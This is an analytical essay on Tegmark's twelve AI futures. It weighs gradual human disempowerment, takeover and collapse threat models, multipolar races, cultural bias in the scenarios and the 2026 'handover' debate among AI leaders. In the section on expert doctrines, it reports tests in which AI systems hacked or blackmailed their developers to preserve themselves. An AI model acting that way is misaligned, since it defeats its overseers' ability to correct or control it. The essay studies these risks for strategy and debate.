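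This could happen without anyone intending it, even if every AI did exactly what its owner asked. Firms that insisted on human oversight would lose business to firms that didn't, and countries would face similar pressure from their rivals. The early stages might not involve independent AIs. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, suggests that workers will first have to compete with teams of humans and AI, which may be more efficient even as their output drifts from human values.

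The process could stop at different points. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable and may grow richer, but their share of influence shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to afford food, land or energy even as the economy booms.

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) draws a related distinction between decisive and accumulative risk. A decisive catastrophe is abrupt, such as a takeover by a superintelligence. In an accumulative one, smaller harms weaken society until a shock brings it down. In Kasirzadeh's example, set in 2040, years of manipulation, surveillance, insecurity and job losses have left the world fragile when a cyberattack blacks out power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, regional conflicts grow into wars, and civilization may never recover.

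Her route ends in a collapse, while Kulveit's could end with a working, growing economy. The collapse does not exactly match any of the twelve futures either. It would be self-destruction if everyone died before superintelligence arrived, but if some people survived, it would not fit reversion, which Tegmark describes as a planned return to simpler technology.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilizations have collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is much more interconnected, as the COVID-19 pandemic showed. Interconnection is a good reason to think a collapse could be global, but a weaker reason to think it would be permanent.

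In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Jedlička (2026) criticizes both accounts for treating the public as onlookers. He argues that the feedback loops in these accounts only make matters worse, whereas real societies resist. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and the Writers Guild of America won rules on the use of AI in 2023. He also expects the United States, the European Union and China to adopt AI at different speeds under different institutions. Fear of superintelligence could mobilize enough people to change its course before anyone builds it.

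This makes a smooth worldwide slide less likely, but it does not show that resistance would succeed. Jedlička admits that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before a revolt. Kulveit and colleagues think that AI-equipped security forces could suppress such a revolt.

None of these authors discusses Tegmark's twelve scenarios. Kasirzadeh cites *Life 3.0* once, as an example of the conventional concern with superintelligence beyond human control, and neither Kulveit and colleagues nor Jedlička cites it. Whether Tegmark should have included a gradual route depends on how prominent the idea was in 2017. The idea certainly existed by then. Kulveit and colleagues trace it to a 2002 paper in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom warned that evolutionary development could slowly erode humanity's core values. Veitas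 and Weinbaum (2014), in *A World of Views*, imagined a more hopeful version, with a continuous transition to a world of many kinds of intelligence, governed by shifting coalitions instead of nation-states. But Kasirzadeh's description of sudden catastrophe as the conventional view suggests that gradual loss was not yet a central fear. By Tegmark's own standard, this omission is easier to excuse than the missing ban on superintelligence.

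### A worked example

An invented example shows how the list applies to a gradual route. Suppose AI systems start out running 10% of the world's wealth and people run the rest. AI-run wealth grows 10% a year and human-run wealth 2%, both compounded continuously. Superintelligence arrives within the first 30 years, and nobody seizes power. After *t* years, the human share is 9 / (9 + e^(0.08*t)).

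| Time | Human share of wealth | Human-run wealth compared with the start | Closest of the twelve scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 90% | The same | None, because nobody has built or blocked superintelligence |
| 30 years | 45% | 1.8 times | Libertarian utopia |
| 60 years | 7% | 3.3 times | Libertarian utopia, if human property is still secure |

AI-run wealth overtakes human-run wealth after about 27 years, but nothing special happens at that point, and people keep getting richer throughout. At both later dates they live peacefully alongside superintelligences and still have their property, which is all that the short definition of the libertarian utopia requires. The other scenarios fit worse because no single AI rules as a dictator or zookeeper, nobody has confined the AIs, and humans have not died out.

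Tegmark's list therefore includes this world, but its label stays the same while people lose most of their economic power. His longer description of the libertarian utopia is more accurate, because in it the machines own most of their zones and nobody could challenge them. This is in effect relative disempowerment, although he calls it a utopia. If the trend continued until people could no longer afford to live, the world would move toward the conquerors scenario, even though no AI had set out to get rid of anyone.

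A falling share of wealth does not prove that people have permanently lost control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost their influence and have no realistic way to regain it. In the example, a tax that moved AI-run wealth to people at a rate of 7.2% a year from the start would hold the split at 90 to 10, with both sides growing 2.8% a year. But a government would have to collect the tax, and Kulveit and colleagues warn that such redistribution makes people dependent on a state that may no longer need them.

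It also matters whether AIs own the wealth or only manage it. *How to Count AIs* (2026) points out that the human owner of an AI-run company will not be inclined to let the company's assets serve the AI's private goals. If such owners kept real control, humans as a group could still direct the economy while running much less of it, although a few owners might direct most of it. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that owners would keep control, because AI would work too fast and on too large a scale for people to supervise.

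The decline could be abrupt even if AI improves steadily. In the economic model of *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), steady progress in AI can gradually reduce the human share of each firm. But if firms already employ either only people or only machines, a small improvement in AI can eliminate the human-only firms all at once.

### One leading developer or several

The race among AI developers in late 2026 looks more like Hanson's picture than Tegmark's opening story. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have models near the frontier, and the best downloadable Chinese models are some months behind. The leading developers also have stronger unreleased models, so public rankings may not show the true gaps.

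But AI now does a growing share of AI research, the process that drives Tegmark's fast takeoff. So far it has not replaced human researchers.

The value of a lead depends on how fast AI is improving, so a close race today does not settle the dispute. If the power of AI doubles once a year, a developer three months ahead has a system about 19% more powerful than its rival's. If it doubles every week, the same lead amounts to 13 doublings, which makes the leader's system more than 8,000 times as powerful. The modest leads Hanson describes would then be enough to produce Tegmark's single winner, unless the technology spread faster than it improved.

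Developers' expectations could also affect the result. According to the essay *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026), the leading Western labs largely seem to be planning for a race that ends with one dominant AI, which they hope to align in time. A developer that expects only one winner has more reason to fear its rivals and act first.

A multipolar world could also go badly while staying multipolar. If every fishing company on a coast had its own AI agent, each agent could serve its owner well by catching a little more, and together they could empty the sea. A single agent working for all the companies would have reason to hold back. Tegmark's instability argument does not cover this danger, since a balance of power could last for centuries and serve people poorly throughout.

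## Cultural assumptions in the list and its use for alignment strategy

Six of the twelve scenarios take their names or definitions from particular political, religious or literary traditions. Two are rival utopias, one based on property rights and the other on abolishing property. Two describe the AI as a god. One takes its title from a novel by George Orwell, and another is modeled on the way of life of the Amish, Christian communities in North America that avoid much modern technology. A reader who grew up with other traditions could reasonably ask whose ideas about the future the list represents.

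Most of the cultural borrowings are only labels. The "1984" scenario would be the same if it were called "police state," and reversion needs only a world of simple farming, which nearly every society has known. Finding a deeper bias requires changing the names and checking whether any cultural assumptions remain in the definitions.

The list still offers a choice between property and equality. Americans will recognize that debate, but many communities have long managed pastures, forests and fisheries in common, under rules that fit neither the libertarian nor the egalitarian utopia. The egalitarian utopia also excludes superintelligence, so a reader who wants both equality and superintelligence has to choose a scenario in which the AI either rules or is confined.

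The single all-powerful being also remains. Conn's summary calls the protector god "essentially omniscient and omnipotent," and the zookeeper is also omnipotent. Christians and Muslims, who together make up more than half of the world's people, both believe in one such god, so the image is not specifically Western. But someone from a tradition with many gods, each powerful in its own domain, might more readily imagine many AIs with limited powers.

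Control is also one-sided throughout. In all six scenarios where people live alongside superintelligence, either people confine the AI or it could overrule them.

### What reviewers noticed

Reviewers have said more about the book's outlook than about the list. John Wyatt's 2020 review finds in it the "breezy optimism and confidence of the Silicon Valley elite." The opening story supports him. The company that owns Prometheus uses its media channels to promote democracy, free trade, and cuts to taxes, social services and military spending, and parties with this program win landslides in one country after another. Tegmark was born in Sweden, but the idea that a platform of cutting social services could win over the world is more American than Swedish.

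The charge of optimism fits the twelve scenarios less well, because Tegmark finds something wrong with each of them. Wyatt himself notices that "a profound pessimism" sometimes breaks through. His objection that Tegmark values information above flesh, in a physicist's version of Platonism, is more relevant to the list. Both utopias include uploaded people, and anyone who believes that a person cannot survive without a body would consider them dead.

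Impett, in the New Left Review, complains that the book has more detail about the Milky Way than about how machine learning works, let alone its role in "global capitalism." He also traces the idea of life as information processing to the cybernetics of the 1940s, which grew largely out of American military research. He is criticizing the whole book, and he is a little harsh about its treatment of capitalism, since Tegmark discusses unemployment and his libertarian utopia describes a world in which machines own most of the property. But none of the twelve definitions distinguishes countries that build superintelligence from those that don't, although the difference could matter enormously to people in the countries that don't.

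In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan (2025) attacks the wider genre, accusing technology leaders of presenting a godlike superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can make it safe. Tegmark uses the same religious imagery, but he insists that the future is still open, and four of his scenarios end without any superintelligence.

Smolin, who reviewed the Russian translation, makes no cultural objection to the list. The names had changed in translation, and his review calls the gatekeeper something like "gateway defense" and the conquerors "the victorious AI." He says that people, cyborgs and uploads can have competing needs, while there is always a single superintelligence, even if it runs on several devices. This is true of most of the scenarios, but not of the libertarian utopia, where superintelligences compete. He also reads Tegmark as expecting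 advanced civilizations to agree about good and evil because each would know almost everything, and regrets that Tegmark never explains how this could work for civilizations organized as differently as the twelve scenarios are. Smolin is only one reader, but his review is a reason not to assume that the list can't work in other cultures.

### Two futures that do not fit

*Imagining AI* (2023), a collection edited by Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, is about how people in different parts of the world picture intelligent machines. It covers the genre as a whole rather than Tegmark's twelve futures specifically. Two invented futures, built from well-known Confucian and southern African ideas, show what is hard to express with his definitions. Neither represents what everyone in a culture wants.

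Confucian ethics attaches duties to roles. A good minister serves the ruler loyally but must also object when the ruler does wrong. A superintelligence in that role would advise governments and protest openly against bad decisions, but leave the final decision to people even though nobody had confined it. Tegmark's list omits this scenario. The AI is free, unlike the enslaved god, does not rule, unlike the benevolent dictator, and is known to everyone, unlike the protector god. The omission matters for alignment strategy as well as for the cultural objection, because many alignment researchers hope for an AI much like this one, which accepts human correction without having to be confined.

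The southern African idea of *ubuntu* is often summed up in the saying that a person is a person through other people. In a future based on this idea, towns and villages might hold their superintelligences in common and judge them by whether they strengthened ties between neighbors. People and machines would live together peacefully, as in the libertarian utopia, but through shared obligations instead of property rights. The egalitarian utopia is closer in spirit, but it has no superintelligence.

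Tegmark has a good defense of the names as teaching devices. "Enslaved god" is easier to remember than a neutral phrase, and it prompts readers to ask whether the arrangement is fair to the AI. He also invited other views through a survey. Its page includes the statement that "we need to include as many voices as possible," and is available in Chinese, French, German, Japanese and Russian as well as English. Even his benevolent dictator gives religious communities zones with their own rules.

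This answer is weaker for the definitions. The dictator's subjects can move freely between sectors, so each tradition becomes an individual choice, and many followers of these traditions do not see them that way. The invitation to disagree also gets lost as the list spreads. Blaze Media's *MIT’s AI future scenarios range from ‘Star Trek’ utopia to human extinction* (2026) credits the twelve outcomes to MIT, which makes one professor's selection look like an institution's finding.

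### Preferences before predictions

The journalist Rose (2017), in *When Machines Run Amok*, thought Tegmark's exercise seemed "divorced from reality" because Tegmark neither refutes nor champions most of his futures. Rose understood that Tegmark wanted readers to decide what should happen, and called the aim noble, "if a tad naive." He lost patience when the promised debate turned out to be on a website full of advertising for the book.

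There is a good case for Tegmark's order of questions, because people who ask only what is likely may treat their own choices as events outside their control. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, described something like this in an October 2026 lecture at Harvard. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said that the AI industry largely accepts a future in which machines run companies and governments. He said people in the industry do not agree that this would be good, but they "share the intuition that it is inevitable."

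In *Handing over humanity*, the biology writer Teslo (2026) describes talking to an employee of a large AI lab soon after she moved to San Francisco. He told her that rule by a hopefully benevolent AI was not his preferred outcome, but that he could not see any other option. Someone who builds the technology while thinking this way has skipped Tegmark's question of which future we want.

But to act on their preferences, readers also need some idea of what is achievable. Suppose a reader gives a world with a wise AI adviser a score of 100, a world with a lasting ban 70, and extinction 0. One campaign would shift 1 percentage point of probability from extinction to the adviser, and another would shift 4 points from extinction to the ban. The first adds 1 point to the expected score, and the second adds 2.8. The reader should support the second campaign, even though it leads to their second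 choice. Rose's complaint is strong here, because Tegmark asks readers for the scores but gives them almost none of the probabilities.

Tegmark's page covers the first 14,866 people to take the survey that accompanied the book. They answered questions much like those that open chapter 5 and chose among the twelve scenarios.

A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 0.8 percentage points. But these respondents chose to take part, and probably included many readers and fans of the book, so the margin means little. If 20% of the public favored the libertarian utopia and were three times as likely as others to take the survey, that option would get 43% of the answers. Adding more volunteers would not correct this. The survey can show that interested people disagree and which answers have at least some supporters, but it cannot show what humanity wants.

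### From a list to a strategy

Someone planning alignment work needs to know how likely each future is, where the paths to them divide, what the early signs would be, and which actions would help in several futures. Smolin observes that Tegmark mostly does not try to estimate likelihoods. The exception is nuclear war, which is almost certain to happen within 10,000 years if its chance is 0.1% a year. Smolin would rather know how to avoid self-destruction over the next 1,000, 100 and especially 10 years. At the same annual rate, the chance of nuclear war is about 10% over a century and 1% over a decade. He points out that simple formulas like this do not work for most of the other scenarios, such as the zookeeper scenario, because their annual probabilities are unknown.

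The points where paths divide are easier to study, as Takahashi's branch points show. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, a 2026 conference paper by Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, sorts experts by their assumptions about the pace of AI and whether people can control it. Under the dominance doctrine, whoever first builds superintelligence can defeat everyone else. Under the extinction doctrine, people lose control of it, and probably die out or become permanently powerless. Under the replacement doctrine, AI takes over much human work but leaves states and economies recognizable.

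The dominance doctrine leads toward Tegmark's enslaved god scenario, and the extinction doctrine toward his conquerors or perhaps zookeeper scenario. Replacement has no clear counterpart, because his scenarios leave little room for AI that is merely very useful. The first two doctrines differ mainly on whether the builders could keep control. Researchers can gather evidence on this, and the paper cites tests in which AI systems hacked or blackmailed their developers to preserve themselves. The paper concedes that the doctrines overlap and that many experts hedge. Its authors work at ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence, and at the AI company Conjecture, so they are not neutral about which doctrine is right.

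Even without probabilities, a planner can use the twelve scenarios to check whether an action would backfire.

| Action | A scenario where it helps | A scenario where it could backfire |
|---|---|---|
| Make AI reliably follow its operators' intentions | Enslaved god with decent owners, who are less likely to lose control | Enslaved god with a tyrant, whose orders it carries out more reliably |
| Stop any one group from controlling the strongest AI | Enslaved god, by keeping it away from a tyrant | Gatekeeper, which works only if one AI can block every rival |
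| Slow down AI development | Conquerors, by leaving more time for alignment research | Self-destruction, if better AI could have prevented a war or pandemic |

Alignment research looks much safer in combination with limits on who gives the orders.

Planners have developed more deliberate versions of this exercise. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* recommends that policymakers test a policy against several futures and keep what works across them. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* reports on a one-day workshop in Ottawa in March 2025, where about 30 security officials, researchers and industry representatives worked through key uncertainties and possible futures. A Canadian think tank and the government's Privy Council Office ran the workshop. The Foresight Institute's AI Pathways project covers only two futures, but it gives each a timeline and describes what would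 make it possible and what trade-offs it would involve.

Ball argues for this kind of work in *The Silent Consensus* (2026), an essay based on his lecture. The urgent problem in October was a wave of software vulnerabilities that AI had found, and he expected another emergency the next month. Governments that only react will make most of their AI policy during such emergencies, without having asked what they are trying to achieve.

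Scenario planning is more trustworthy for finding weak policies than for predicting which future will arrive. The Centre for Future Generations warns in its account of its methods that rapid feedback loops and high-stakes decisions make long-range planning for AI difficult, and it does not claim that others could replicate its approach. A detailed story can also seem more likely than it is. If a scenario needs ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the whole sequence has only about an 11% chance of happening.

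### The dispute of November 2026

An argument among AI leaders tests whether Tegmark's end states clarify a real decision. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (November 25, 2026), Mills reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and often should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems, an idea people had started calling "handover." Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay" with it, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he wanted people to have agency over the future.

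Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that Amodei wants AI to remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes." Axios stood by Mills's article, which it had published.

Tegmark's categories help show what slogans about AI futures leave unclear. Mills quotes an old Anthropic slide, which came out in a court case, describing a "utopia ruled by god in a box." The phrase combines Tegmark's enslaved god, which is confined, with his benevolent dictator, which rules, and doesn't specify whether the people outside the box could overrule the AI inside it. Elon Musk's prediction that humans will be "like pet Labradors" could describe either the benevolent dictator or the zookeeper, depending on how the humans feel.

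The handover Teslo describes, in which people live comfortably in a civilization they no longer direct, is close to Tegmark's "benevolent dictator" scenario. The blunt name makes it harder to forget that someone has lost power. But Teslo also asks when most of humanity would have consented, and Tegmark's definition doesn't address this, because it requires only that most people approve once the AI is in charge.

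The categories are less helpful for describing what the executives disagree about. Amodei called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea," according to Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*. Castro reports that Altman also used the words "terrible idea" about a gradual handover of society's future. If both men reject the benevolent dictator, that category cannot distinguish their positions. Amodei accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control while building much the same products, and Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, agreed.

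How many decisions AI should make remains in dispute. Amodei distinguishes governing a society from completing a task such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. His view of automating such tasks is "mixed," and he would consider limits where AI builds the next generation of AI too independently or where people need time to adapt to job losses. Some decisions are hard to place in either category. Mills notes that in a 2024 essay Amodei described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people. Distributing resources is a task, but it is also a large part of what a parliament does.

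The twelve scenarios cover the two ends of this range, from a gatekeeper that takes one decision away from people to a benevolent dictator that can take any of them. More recent lists include options between these extremes. Parekh (2026), in a newsletter on "handoverism," names five versions: Kemalist AI, President Claude, Parliament of Angels, Night Watchman and God. The last matches the version that Teslo thinks the blogger Scott Alexander prefers, in which people make sure a godlike AI is aligned and then ask it to "please arrange the world as you see fit." Parekh would rather have billions of AIs working for eight billion people.

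Williams (2026) disputes Amodei's denial in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, arguing that readers can reasonably infer support for handover from Amodei's writing and that other Anthropic leaders have expressed it more explicitly. Williams also cites Teslo's estimate that 30% to 40% of the AI safety community favors handover. The estimate is one observer's impression rather than a poll result, but even a much smaller share would make handover an open question at the companies building AI.

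Whether people can take decisions back may matter more than how many they hand over. Suppose a parliament lets an AI run the national power grid. If it can repeal the law and engineers can still run the grid themselves, it has delegated a task. If the engineers retired years ago and nobody else understands the system, the parliament has lost control of the grid, even if it repeals the law. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears that people could lose control of finance, politics and science in the same way within 20 years. Tegmark's definitions would not cover this change, because the AI need not rule anyone and people need not have confined it.
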